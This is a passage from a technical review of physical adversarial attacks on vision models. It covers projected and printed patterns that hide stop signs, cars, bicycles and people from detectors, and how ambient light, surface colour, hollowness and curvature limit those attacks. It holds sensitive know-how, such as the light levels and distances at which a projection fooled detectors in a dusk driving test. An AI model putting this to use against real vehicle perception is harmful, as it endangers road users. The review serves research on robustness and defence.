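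Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe the same limit geometrically. All the colours a projector can send form a box, with red, green and blue as its three dimensions, and $V$ turns this box into the set of colours the camera can see. If the surface barely responds to one or two of the colours, the box becomes very thin. In the example, the red face's box has about 1/340 of the volume of the lettering's box. The optimisation then has far fewer colours to choose from, though they may still be enough to fool a particular model.

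### Contrast against the surrounding light

The projector in the SLAP experiments put roughly 800 lux of white light on the sign. With $A$ lux of ambient light, the brightest point of a pattern is brighter than the darkest, on a surface of one colour, by a factor of

$$\frac{\rho\,(800 + A)}{\rho\,A} = \frac{800 + A}{A}$$

The brightness ratio between the lightest and darkest parts of the projected pattern is 7.7 in ambient light of 120 lux and 2.3 at 600 lux. On a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux, it is only 1.04. The projection would match the print's ratio of 16 only if the ambient light fell to about 53 lux.

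A projection is harder for a camera to detect on a black surface than on a white one, even though the formula gives both the same contrast because $\rho$ cancels out. If a black surface reflects 4% of the light, 800 lux of projected light adds 32 units to what the camera receives, compared with 640 from a white surface that reflects 80%. Camera noise or a reflection from elsewhere in the room can more easily hide the smaller difference.

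Noise matters even indoors. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, the researchers photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels changed value from one photograph to the next. Many of those changes may have been tiny, but they could still obscure a faint projection, which also changes pixel values only slightly.

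Cameras also adjust themselves to the scene. As Lovisotto and colleagues raised the ambient light from 120 to 600 lux, the camera they used for sampling colours automatically shortened its exposure from 33 to 9 milliseconds. If we multiply light by exposure time, the recorded ambient light rose by only about a third, while the recorded light from the projector fell by nearly three quarters. Brighter surroundings therefore left the sign looking about as bright as before, with a weaker pattern on it. (This ignores the camera's other automatic settings, such as its sensitivity.)

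The formula also leaves out the camera's tone curve, which compresses bright values before the picture is saved. With a typical curve, 4% more light raises a pixel value of 200 to about 204. Extra light has no effect on a pixel that is already at its maximum value. The 800 lux figure is for white light, and pure red or pure blue light provides only part of that.

### The stop sign from 120 to 600 lux

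Lovisotto and colleagues tested the sign indoors at five light levels, using two sign classifiers, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, and two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN. They optimised a new projection for each model at each level, then filmed from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side, which gave at least 3,438 frames per projection. The percentages are the share of frames in which the model did not report a stop sign.

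| Ambient light | Contrast ratio | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 99.96% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 180 lux | 5.4 | 90.53% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 300 lux | 3.7 | 56.51% | 99.81% | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 440 lux | 2.8 | 56.34% | 98.44% | 49.5% | 3.3% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 12.79% | 69.05% | 17.8% | 0.4% |

The attack's success fell for every model, but at very different light levels. At 300 lux, with the same sign and projector, it almost always worked on LISA-CNN and almost always failed on Mask-RCNN. The light level at which a sign becomes safe therefore depends on the model. Mask-RCNN may resist the attack partly because it sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a projection onto the sign's face does not change.

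The paper's figures for the two classifiers are not entirely consistent. A second table, on how well projections made for one model work on another, gives success rates at 600 lux of 7.2% for GTSRB-CNN and 57.5% for LISA-CNN. Both tables show success rates falling, which matters more than the exact percentages.

Part of that fall appeared in simulation, before anything was projected. During optimisation, the computer simulates the sign in its predicted colours and calculates a loss, which is close to zero when the simulated attack succeeds. Between 120 and 600 lux, the final loss rose from 0.01 to 9.12 for GTSRB-CNN and from 0.09 to 1.80 for YOLOv3. The optimisation could not find a good pattern in the colours that were still available, so a poor match between simulation and reality is not the main explanation.

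However, the experiment changed the light sources as well as the brightness. The 120 and 180 lux settings used the hall's ceiling lights, while the three brighter settings added a floodlight pointed at the sign. A lamp aimed at a metal sign can create highlights on it, and daylight of the same strength might have a different effect.

There was also no control projection, though the projections made for other models partly fill the gap. At 120 lux, the pattern optimised for YOLOv3 never hid the sign from GTSRB-CNN, while the pattern optimised for GTSRB-CNN hid it in 99.9% of the frames in that test, so bright light alone was clearly not enough to hide the sign. At 600 lux, the YOLOv3 pattern fooled GTSRB-CNN in 32.5% of frames, compared with 7.2% for the pattern made for it. Something other than successful optimisation against GTSRB-CNN must have caused those errors.

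### Dusk and daylight

The researchers then took the sign outdoors shortly before sunset, when the ambient light on it was about 120 lux, and reused the patterns from the 120 lux indoor test. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, filming from 18 metres away until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. Both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77%.

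This is good evidence that the indoor result carries over to a real approach at dusk, but it isn't evidence about noon. Lovisotto and colleagues expect the attack to be feasible below about 400 lux, which they give as typical for sunrise or sunset on a clear day. An overcast sunset can be as dark as 40 lux. The highest level they tested indoors was 600 lux, so the conclusion that the attack fails in full sun is extrapolated from contrast calculations. The extrapolation is fairly safe for this kind of attack, because a projection in 18,000 lux of sunlight would need 24,000 lux just to match the contrast of the 600 lux test, in which most attacks failed. That is thirty times the projected light the sign received in that test.

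Other outdoor results are harder to use because they don't include light levels. In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) tinted whole objects with a single projected colour to fool image classifiers. They succeeded in 100% of indoor tests and 82.14% of outdoor ones. Their simulation blends the projected colour into the picture with a simple formula and does not measure how the surface responds. A flat tint doesn't rely on contrast between light and dark areas, so brighter surroundings may weaken it less than they would a pattern. The success rate fell outdoors, as expected, but without lux readings it can't be compared directly with the stop sign result.

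PAPLA, the method that optimises a pattern while projecting it, also worked outdoors. The detector YOLOv4 initially gave both a parked car and a stop sign a confidence score of 0.95. The car's score fell to 0 and the sign's to 0.39, with large fluctuations along the way.

### A test that found little effect of ambient light

The PAPLA paper also varied ambient light in the 81 toy-car runs that showed the strong effect of distance. The median reduction in YOLOv3's confidence fell from 12.67% at 100 lux to 10.56% at 200 and 8.86% at 400. If ambient light had no effect, differences at least this large would appear by chance in about one experiment in three ($p \approx 0.33$). The paper concludes that the method is robust to varying light.

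That conclusion is too strong. A non-significant result means that the experiment could not distinguish an effect from chance, and the medians do fall steadily as the light increases. The test was also unlikely to detect an effect, because a third of the runs took place at half a metre, where the patch was already almost useless and brighter light could hardly make it worse. The paper later lists lighting among the factors that affect PAPLA's performance.

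The results for projector strength are similar. The median reduction was 6.74% with the weakest projector, 9.18% with the middle one and 29.60% with the strongest, which emitted more than three times as much light as the weakest. Differences this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the statistical support is weak, but physics would also lead us to expect a stronger projector to have a larger effect.

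SLAP and PAPLA hardly disagree about YOLOv3, the model both tested, although their results appear contradictory. SLAP's success against YOLOv3 fell by only 3.5 percentage points between 120 and 300 lux. It fell steeply between 300 and 440 lux, but PAPLA stopped at 400. If PAPLA had tested Mask-RCNN or gone to 600 lux, it might have found a clear effect of ambient light.

The studies also measured different things. SLAP counted the frames in which a detection disappeared, while PAPLA averaged the fall in confidence, so a pattern that pushes the score just below the detection threshold counts as a full success in SLAP but only a partial one in PAPLA. SLAP's pattern could cover the whole face of a 60 cm sign, while PAPLA's was a 4.5 cm patch on a 33 cm car. The contrast ratios may have differed too. To keep SLAP's best ratio of 7.7 in 400 lux of ambient light, a projector would have to put nearly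 2,700 lux on the surface. PAPLA reports the projectors' total output but not how much light reached the car, so its ratios are unknown.

Both studies re-optimised the pattern for each light level, so neither shows how well a fixed pattern would work if the weather changed. The dusk test does show that a fixed pattern can still work when moved from indoors to outdoors at the same light level.

### Six cups that differ only in colour

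The same PAPLA study provides the clearest test of surface colour. The researchers projected a 4 cm square patch onto each of six ceramic cups that differed only in colour. They kept the camera position and room light (100 lux) constant, optimised a new pattern for each run, and averaged three runs per cup. The attack targeted Faster R-CNN and used only natural-looking patterns.

| Colour of cup | Reduction in Faster R-CNN's confidence |
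|---|---|
| White | 100% |
| Light grey | 100% |
| Yellow | 100% |
| Green | 78.44% |
| Orange | 46.22% |
| Blue | 44.76% |

Colour is the obvious explanation for the differences, because shape, size and coverage were the same. The researchers attribute them to how dark each cup was, since lighter surfaces show a projection more clearly. This fits the white, grey and blue cups well, but orange is usually lighter than green, and the orange cup did much worse than the green one.

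The number of colours a surface reflects may matter as well as the total amount of light. White and grey surfaces reflect red, green and blue, and yellow ones reflect red and green. Green, orange and blue surfaces each reflect mainly one of the three, so a projector can produce fewer colours on them, as on the red sign. This is a guess from the optics, and without the reflectance of each cup we can't separate this effect from that of how dark the cup is.

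Each cup was also tested only three times, and the results don't show how much the runs varied, so the gap between orange and blue probably isn't meaningful. The first three cups all reached the maximum, so they can't be ranked against each other. The experiment didn't include a black cup, which would have been the hardest case, or a control projection, such as a bright square of plain light on a white cup, which might also have lowered the detector's confidence.

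Still, the comparison shows that usable area alone does not explain which objects are vulnerable. Every cup had the same area for the patch, but on three of them the detector's confidence did not fall to zero. A printed patch would not have faced this limit, because an opaque print looks much the same on a blue cup as on a white one.

### Black, glossy, reflective and transparent surfaces

Matt surfaces scatter light in all directions, so a camera sees roughly the same projected colour from any position. A glossy surface also acts partly as a mirror. It reflects some of the projector's light in one direction, which may miss the camera, and the camera also sees reflections of lamps and windows that the pattern can't remove.

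Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore expect fabric and rough surfaces to be easy targets and reflective ones to be hard. They name an apple as a hard target because it reflects the light, and a bright red shirt because its red pixels are already so strong that more red light makes little difference. So a fabric's colour can cancel the advantage of its texture. Their reasoning is based on a simplified classifier and a few example objects, and it doesn't give a success rate for each material. PAPLA completely hid three ceramic cups, which usually have a shiny glaze, so gloss may not be a complete barrier.

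*VIPA*, the 2026 method that designs one projection for many camera positions, modelled very dark surfaces poorly. It first builds a three-dimensional model of the scene, including how much light each point reflects and how rough the surface is. On a basketball with deep brown and black areas, the model was inaccurate because the surface absorbed much of the projected light and its edges blended into the shadows. This shows that dark objects are hard to model with projected light, but the failure happened before the attack itself, so a method that doesn't need such a model might do better.

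Gnanasambandam and colleagues, however, give a basketball as an example of an object that responds well to projected light. Both claims can be right, because basketballs vary in material and colour, and an ordinary orange one reflects plenty of red light. General lists of easy and hard objects are unreliable for this reason.

Road signs usually carry retroreflective sheeting, which sends light back towards its source so that drivers can see the sign in their own headlights. Lovisotto and colleagues say that signs are easier targets than other objects because they reflect so much light, but they did not compare materials. Retroreflection could also weaken a projection, because the sheeting would return much of the projected light towards the projector instead of the car's camera, and would return the car's own unpatterned headlight beam to the car. In the driving test, ordinary headlights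 made no noticeable difference. The researchers expect full-beam headlights to weaken the attack but did not test them.

Infrared light might avoid some of the colour limits. Many camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which people can't see, unless a filter blocks it. Paint that absorbs green and blue may reflect infrared well, so the calculation for the red sign would no longer apply. The PAPLA paper cites a 2024 study that reflected infrared laser light off traffic signs, but doesn't give that study's results. PAPLA's own experiments used only visible light.

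The evidence is weakest for transparent objects. Most of the light passes through clear glass and lands on whatever is behind it, so the pattern should appear faintly on the object and more strongly on the background. Lovisotto and colleagues show photographs in which a projection hid a bottle from YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN at 180 lux. They report no success rate for the bottle, and one with a label or coloured contents would show a projection very differently from a clear, empty one.

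### Projector studies since 2025

The newest projector work has focused on problems other than light and material. *CAPAA* (2025) tested ten objects from seven camera poses and fooled its three target classifiers in 82.02% of cases on average. *VIPA* had an average success rate of 74.89% on five scenes when any wrong label counted, and 32.00% when the classifier had to give a label the attacker chose. Neither paper breaks its results down by ambient light or material, so they don't update the measurements on the stop sign and the cups.

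VIPA suggests, however, that a projection doesn't always need strong contrast. Its successful patterns changed the colours in the picture by about 1.6 on average on a standard scale of perceived difference, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference people notice. Those tests used classifiers at a distance of less than a metre, and the projector also lit the scene around the object. Hiding a sign from a detector 12 metres away is harder and seems to need much more light. A low contrast ratio is therefore strong evidence that a SLAP-style attack will fail, but weaker evidence that an attempt to change a classifier's label at close range will fail.

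The lux levels at which SLAP failed were measured on four older networks. Those networks differed so much at 300 lux that their results can't predict the light level at which a current model would stop being fooled. According to *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), most earlier light attacks targeted convolutional networks, often for reading traffic signs, rather than newer models that process images and text together. Newer designs are not immune to projected light, however, since VIPA included two more recent classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt v2.

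## Why are bicycles, scissors and other hollow objects hard to target?

Bicycles and scissors are the usual examples of objects with too little surface to attack, although the researchers who cite them did not attack either one. Lovisotto and colleagues consider a bike a hard target for both prints and projections, but *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, the PAPLA paper, describes printed patches as better suited to hollow objects because a patch cannot be projected onto them.

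Both statements are assertions, not test results. Lovisotto and colleagues tested two kinds of road sign and a bottle. The PAPLA experiments used a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, on the assumption that the target has a surface suitable for projection. Published physical tests on bicycles, cyclists or drones are hard to find, and new work still concentrates on people, as in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). Support for the bicycle claim therefore comes from optics and from tests on other objects.

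### Where the light goes

Only part of a projector's light lands on a bicycle. The rest passes through the gaps in the frame and wheels and falls more dimly on whatever is behind. In the SLAP experiments, the projector stood 2 metres from the sign and put about 800 lux on it. If a bicycle stood in the sign's place with a wall 3 metres behind it, the wall would receive about 128 lux, because the light would have spread over 6.25 times the area.

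The light on the bicycle and the light on the wall line up into one picture only for a camera in the projector's exact position. From anywhere else the two parts are out of line, and they shift against each other as the camera moves. The example camera from earlier has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If it is 10 metres from the bicycle and moves half a metre sideways, the bicycle shifts 50 pixels in the picture and the wall about 38, so the light on the wall slides about 12 pixels relative to the frame. That is four times the width of a 3 cm tube, which covers 3 pixels at that distance.

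A pattern printed on the tubes also has to work against whatever background shows through the gaps, which changes with every viewpoint and is outside the attacker's control. Optimising the pattern over many simulated backgrounds can help, but this generally requires a larger change, and thin tubes leave little room for one.

Projected light that misses a bicycle can still affect the detector's score if it falls inside the detector's box, so an attack may be possible on a bicycle parked against a pale wall. But the attack would depend on the wall's surface, and it would probably fail if the same bicycle stood in front of an open road.

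### A bicycle tube on the SLAP grid

Lovisotto and colleagues divided their projected pattern into a 25 by 25 grid of single-colour cells so that the same projection would work at different viewing distances. On their 600 mm sign, each cell was 24 mm wide.

For comparison, suppose an ordinary adult bicycle has three main frame tubes, each 30 mm thick and 55 cm long, and sits in a detector's box 1.7 metres wide and 1 metre high. With these assumed round numbers, each tube is little more than one cell wide.

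| | Stop sign | Three main tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Surface facing the camera | 0.30 m² | 0.05 m² |
| Cells that fit | about 520 | about 70, in single file |
| Colour values to optimise (three per cell) | about 1,550 | about 210 |
| Share of the detector's box | 83% | 3% |

A bicycle's fork, wheels and handlebars add some surface, but much of it is narrower than the main tubes. Tyres are usually black rubber, on which a projection hardly shows. Scissors have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Their blades are narrow and often made of polished steel, and their handles are mostly holes.

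Smaller cells would fit more of the pattern onto a tube, but only a nearby camera could resolve them. The smallest sign that Lovisotto and colleagues simulated was 25 pixels across, so each cell was one pixel wide. At the distance where a sign appears that small, three 10 mm cells side by side on a tube would blend into one or two pixels.

Narrow strips are also a poor surface for patterns meant to fool a convolutional network. Each unit in YOLOv3's first layer responds to a block of 3 by 3 pixels. When the sign is 25 pixels across, a tube at the same distance is 1.25 pixels wide, so every block that touches the tube also contains background. At the largest simulated size, 90 pixels, the tube is 4.5 pixels wide and some blocks fit inside it. But units in later layers respond to larger areas, so they still mix the pattern with whatever shows through the gaps.

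An adversarial pattern doesn't have to be in one piece. In a 2018 attack on stop signs, two separate bars worked almost as well indoors as a pattern covering the full octagon, against the detector they were made for. But the space between those bars was always the same red sign, while the background visible between a bicycle's tubes can change from a hedge to a parked van from one video frame to the next.

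Aiming is harder too. A projection that lands 15 mm to one side still covers more than 97% of a 600 mm sign, but half of the strip meant for a 30 mm tube misses the tube.

### Is 3% of the box too little?

The main reason to expect hollow objects to be hard targets is that a pattern on them fills only a small share of the bounding box, but its coverage ratio can still be high. A pattern on every tube of a bicycle would cover almost all of the bicycle's visible surface, even though it covered only a few per cent of the box. It would also leave the detector little other evidence to use, since most of the evidence for a bicycle is in the strips that the pattern covers.

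Which share matters more depends on what the detector has learned. A pattern on the tubes could change most of the evidence if the detector relies mainly on their colour and texture, but would leave much of it in place if the detector relies mainly on the outline of two circles joined by a frame. Mask-RCNN sometimes recognised the SLAP stop sign by its octagonal outline alone, and a bicycle's outline is far more distinctive than an octagon. This supports the claim that bicycles are hard to hide, but confirming it would require a test with patterned tubes.

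### What a printed sheet changes

An attacker can bridge the gaps with a sheet of paper or card, which carries the pattern in place of the bicycle's own surface. A sheet 40 cm square has an unbroken area of 0.16 square metres, more than three times the area of the three main tubes.

This resolves much of the disagreement. Lovisotto and colleagues are right if usable area means only the object's existing surface, because a print cut to fit the tubes would be as narrow as a projection, although it would have better colours and no aiming problem. The exception for printed patches makes sense if the attacker may attach something larger.

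Even where a projection can't be used, a printed patch won't necessarily work. In one set of PAPLA tests on five objects, YOLOv3's average score was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a pattern inserted digitally and 0.88 with the same pattern printed. The potted plant had the most gaps of the five, and its score was slightly higher with the printed patch (0.87) than without one (0.81). On Faster R-CNN, the plant scored 0.89 with a printed patch and 0.88 without one. Digitally inserted patterns had lowered its score to 0.25 on YOLOv3 and 0.59 on Faster R-CNN.

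A sheet also changes the object's appearance even when it is blank. It hides some of the tubes and the background between them, and it puts a solid rectangle where there would normally be gaps. Researchers therefore can't attribute a missed detection to the pattern unless they compare the patterned sheet with a control patch.

Cao and colleagues compared a blank sheet of paper with an optimised pattern on a solid target, a person filmed from a car driving towards them. The detector found the person with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, so covering part of the chest wasn't enough to hide them. It missed them when the pattern was printed on an A4 sheet.

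A comparison with a blank sheet can't rule out that any busy, colourful print would have the same effect. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), a study of posters and clothing that hide people, also tested its best poster upside down as a stricter control, keeping the size, colours and texture the same. The upside-down poster performed poorly, so the effect came from the particular arrangement of the pattern.

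### Grey patches on bicycles and chairs

The same study comes closest to testing a sheet on a bicycle, although it ran entirely on a computer. The researchers optimised one patch to hide people, one to hide horses and one to hide buses. They then applied each patch to all 20 object classes in Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and compared the results with those from a plain grey patch.

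The scores below are average precision, as in the overhead tests, but for a single class and on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Object | No patch | Grey patch | Patch for people | Patch for horses | Patch for buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 82.2 | 19.0 | 14.6 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Motorbike | 81.4 | 15.9 | 12.3 | 26.6 | 20.7 |
| Chair | 57.2 | 9.8 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Bottle | 64.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
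| Car | 86.5 | 19.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Television | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 35.3 | 29.5 |

A plain grey patch cut the bicycle score from 82.2 to 19.0. The optimised patch for people cut it to 14.6, so grey alone accounts for 93% of that fall. The other two optimised patches lowered the score less than grey did. Without the grey patch for comparison, the patch for people would look like a successful attack on bicycles. For televisions, grey accounted for only about a fifth of the fall caused by the patch for people.

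The other rows don't support a special rule for hollow objects such as bicycles, in which a sheet hides the object by covering it and the pattern adds almost nothing. Covering also accounted for 91% of the fall for bottles and 88% for cars, which are solid. Chairs often have thin legs and open backs, yet all three optimised patches beat grey on them, and the patch for people left almost no correct detections of chairs.

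Bicycles kept the highest score of all 20 classes under the patch designed for people, which fits the claim that they are hard to hide. But buses, which have about as much flat surface as any road user, came second at 13.5, so hollowness may not explain the result. The researchers also never optimised a patch for bicycles, and one might work better.

### A tennis racket compared with a bottle

The nearest physical evidence comes from a test that included a tennis racket. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) set up an indoor scene with a racket, a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed a patch on ordinary paper in several sizes, placed it over one object at a time and recorded YOLOv5's confidence.

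| Patch size | Picture of a person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| 4 × 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.874 |
| 7 × 7 cm | 0.166 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 0.86 |
| 11 × 11 cm | 0 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.088 |
| 16 × 16 cm | 0 | Not valid | Not valid | 0 |

The 7 cm patch hid the solid bottle almost completely but hardly affected the racket, which is mostly gaps. As the PAPLA paper would predict, a printed sheet could still hide the racket, but it took the 11 cm patch, which has about two and a half times the area.

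The entries marked "not valid" are sizes at which the patch covered too much of the object. Schack and colleagues checked for this with a control patch of random noise. They accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the control than with the optimised patch.

That rule can't have applied to every entry, because the racket scored 0.86 at 7 cm and a control score 0.3 higher would exceed the maximum of 1. The rule presumably applied only where confidence had fallen a long way. It's also fairly loose: for the racket at 11 cm, a control score of 0.39 would have passed, but covering would then have caused more than half of the fall from 0.915 to 0.088. The result shows that the optimised pattern contributed to the fall, but not that it caused most of it.

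### What else could explain the racket

Size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Rackets are larger than bottles, so the same patch covers a smaller share of them. The stringed area of a common racket is about 650 square centimetres, and a bottle 7 cm wide and 25 cm tall presents about 175. With these assumed sizes, the coverage ratios and scores line up quite well:

| Object and patch | Coverage ratio | Confidence |
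|---|---|---|
| Racket, 7 cm | 8% | 0.86 |
| Bottle, 4 cm | 9% | 0.55 |
| Racket, 11 cm | 19% | 0.088 |
| Bottle, 7 cm | 28% | 0.003 |

Both objects remained detectable below 10% and almost disappeared above 18%. If the real objects were close to these sizes, coverage could explain most of the difference without any special effect from the strings or the gaps between them.

Rackets may also be hard to target because, as Schack and colleagues suggest, they are rare in the photographs used to train the detector and optimise the patch. These photographs came from COCO, a large labelled collection in which people appear more than 250,000 times, bottles and cups about 25,000 times each, and tennis rackets only about 5,000 times. With so few rackets in the images, the optimisation gains little from finding a pattern that hides them. This explanation is plausible but unrelated to the racket's shape.

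The racket also started with the highest score, 0.915, so it had further to fall before the detector missed it. This probably doesn't explain the result at 7 cm, because the patch had less effect on the racket even after accounting for the starting score. If we convert the average scores to the unbounded number $z$ from the earlier formula, the 7 cm patch lowered the racket's $z$ by about 0.6 and the plant's by about 1.4.

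A comparison that changed only the gaps would be much more informative. For example, stretching plain cloth over the head of the same racket would make it solid while keeping its size and outline. If the detector still recognised the covered racket without the patch, but the patch hid it more easily than the uncovered one, the gaps would be the likely cause of the difference.

### How fragile the racket result was

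Even the 11 cm patch worked on the racket only under some conditions. Turning the patch by 30 degrees around one axis raised the confidence score for the racket to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. At the same angles, the scores for the bottle, which had a smaller patch, were only 0.24 and 0.

Light made an even larger difference. The researchers fixed the camera's exposure, so a brighter room produced a brighter picture.

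| Room light | Bottle, 7 cm patch | Tennis racket, 11 cm patch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.258 | 0 |
| 10 lux | 0.067 | 0.06 |
| 15 lux | 0 | 0.377 |
| 25 lux | 0 | 0.601 |
| 45 lux | 0 | 0.75 |

As the room got brighter, the attack on the bottle improved, while the attack on the racket almost stopped working. Schack and colleagues have no firm explanation and say the difference needs further testing. At the lowest light levels, the detector may also have had trouble detecting the racket at all. A racket with an 11 cm patch scored 0.75 in a room that was still dim by ordinary standards, so 0.088 is not a general score for that combination.

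These tests were also limited to one scene, one racket and one detector, and the patch had to face the camera almost directly. The scores varied a lot between frames. At 11 cm the racket's average score was 0.088, with a standard deviation of 0.139, which suggests that YOLOv5 missed it in most frames and found it with moderate confidence in others.

The plant's result is hard to explain by gaps or area alone. It kept a score of 0.457 under the 11 cm patch, while the racket fell to 0.088. The gaps between its leaves may have made it resistant, but so may its size or irregular outline. The plant also seems to have come close to failing the control rule at 7 cm, where the control needed a score of at least 0.82 and the plant scored only 0.814 without any patch.

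A spoon is thin but not hollow. A 7 cm patch lowered the model's confidence in a spoon from 0.768 to 0.162. The patch was probably wider than the spoon, so most of the pattern was beside it. Thinness alone evidently doesn't protect an object from a patch that extends past its edges. But a patch that large also hides a good part of the spoon, and the published score doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the pattern.

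### Bicycles are not special to the detector

Hollow objects might instead be hard to hide because detectors recognise them unusually well. Digital tests give no evidence of this for bicycles. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) inserted a 40-by-40-pixel pattern into the corner of photographs, without fitting it to any object, and measured average precision for each class, as in the grey-patch comparison.

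| Object | Faster R-CNN, no patch | Faster R-CNN, corner patch | YOLO, no patch | YOLO, corner patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 80.2 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 1.5 |
| Car | 86.7 | 9.8 | 74.0 | 9.1 |
| Chair | 55.7 | 11.2 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
| Bus | 81.1 | 0 | 73.4 | 0 |

Both detectors failed on bicycles about as completely as on buses, and slightly more so than on cars. Liu and colleagues report some averages that don't match their per-class figures (they give YOLO's average over all 20 classes as 0, although the individual scores average 3.4), but the drop in bicycle scores is far larger than any of these discrepancies.

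These were old detectors, and the researchers edited the image files directly, so the numbers don't measure how well a real patch would work. They do suggest that any protection a bicycle has comes from the difficulty of putting a pattern on it, which a pattern that doesn't need the bicycle's surface would avoid. Covering the object can't explain such results either. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this with corner patches that never overlapped the target. Optimised patches reduced YOLOv2's accuracy, while plain white and random-noise patches in the same corner did not.

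## What changes when the target is curved, flexible or moving?

A car or a person has far more surface than a bicycle, but a camera sees only the side facing it. Parts of that side that angle away from the camera look narrower than they are, and a flat pattern wrapped around a curve looks bent. If the target moves, the visible area and the distortion change from frame to frame.

### How much the viewing angle costs

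A flat surface looks smaller when the camera isn't directly in front of it. If the camera is at an angle $\theta$ from head-on, a surface of area $A$ has an apparent area of

$$A_{\text{seen}} = A\cos\theta$$

A surface turned by 30° loses 13% of its apparent area, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so it loses half. The 20 cm patch in the stop-sign example is 20 pixels wide at 10 metres when it faces the camera. Its width would shrink to about 17 pixels at 30° and 10 at 60°, while its height would stay the same.

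A surface loses apparent area faster the further it turns from the camera. A panel that faces the camera keeps 94% of its apparent area if the camera moves 20° to the side. A panel already turned 60° away drops from 50% to 17% when the angle grows by the same 20°. A curved object always has some surface turned steeply away from the camera, so a small change of viewpoint can hide much of a pattern near the object's visible edge.

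If a person's torso is a cylinder 1 metre around, a patch 25 cm wide on the chest wraps a quarter of the way around it.

| Camera angle | Apparent width, flat patch | Apparent width, patch on torso | Pattern hidden behind the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 87% | 87% | 0% |
| 60° | 50% | 52% | 17% |
| 90° | 0% | 21% | 50% |

The widths are relative to the same patch seen from the front. Curvature keeps part of the pattern visible from the side, but half of it is hidden and the rest is badly compressed.

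On a round object, the edges of a projection are both narrower and fainter than the middle. When a surface is turned away from the projector, the beam spreads over a larger area, so its illuminance falls with the cosine of the angle. If 800 lux reaches a surface that faces the projector, 400 lux reaches one turned 60° away. In 120 lux of ambient light, this lowers the contrast ratio from 7.7 to 4.3.

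These geometric losses don't explain every effect of angle. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* varied the camera angle in PAPLA's 81 toy-car runs. The median reduction in YOLOv3's confidence was 45.49% head-on, 10.51% at 20° to one side and 6.34% at 20° to the other. A 20° turn removes only 6% of the patch's apparent area, and the researchers optimised a new pattern for each run. YOLOv3's initial confidence may have been higher from an angle, where two sides of the car were visible. The results could also be due to chance, since differences this large would appear about 11% of the time if angle had no effect.

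### Thin-plate-spline warping

To optimise a pattern for a bent surface, a researcher has to predict how the pattern will look on it. Thin-plate-spline warping does this without measuring the surface's shape. It moves a few points in a picture to new positions and shifts everything between them as smoothly as possible. The method is named after a thin sheet of metal, which, when pinned at a few points, settles into the smoothest shape that passes through all of them.

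A point at $(x, y)$ on the flat pattern moves to a new horizontal position

$$x' = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,r_i^2\log r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from the point to the $i$-th pinned point. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern. The sum adds local bends, and each weight $w_i$ sets how strongly one pinned point contributes. A second equation of the same form gives the vertical position.

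The pinned points are usually the corners of a checkerboard. The researcher puts the checkerboard on the object, photographs it, and marks the same corners in the flat image and the photograph. The computer then finds the weights that move each corner from its position in the flat image to its position in the photograph, and it can apply the same warp to any other pattern.

Each photographed set of wrinkles in cloth gives a different warp, and the optimisation can use many of these warps just as it uses simulated changes of distance or brightness. Niederhut describes a 2019 T-shirt attack in which Xu and colleagues used this method and reported about 63% success against YOLOv2 in physical tests. It was one of the attacks he could not reproduce from screenshots.

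This kind of warp moves every part of the pattern to somewhere in the picture, so it can't hide the parts that would disappear into a fold or around the side of the body. It also doesn't add the shadows that folds create, and each warp fits only one viewpoint.

### A projection on a model car

Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, projected a pattern onto a car instead of a flat sign, using thin-plate splines to warp the pattern and a colour model similar to the one in SLAP. They tested the attack on a 1/10-scale remote-control car in a lecture room, with the projector 1.5 to 2.5 metres away. They filmed the car with a phone that slid from 20° on one side to 20° on the other, at 100, 200 and 500 lux, and counted the frames in which the detector did not report a car.

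The attack reached 100% against YOLOv3 at 100 lux, from 1.5 to 2 metres away and within 7.5° of head-on. The averages at 1.5 metres are much lower:

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, projection | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

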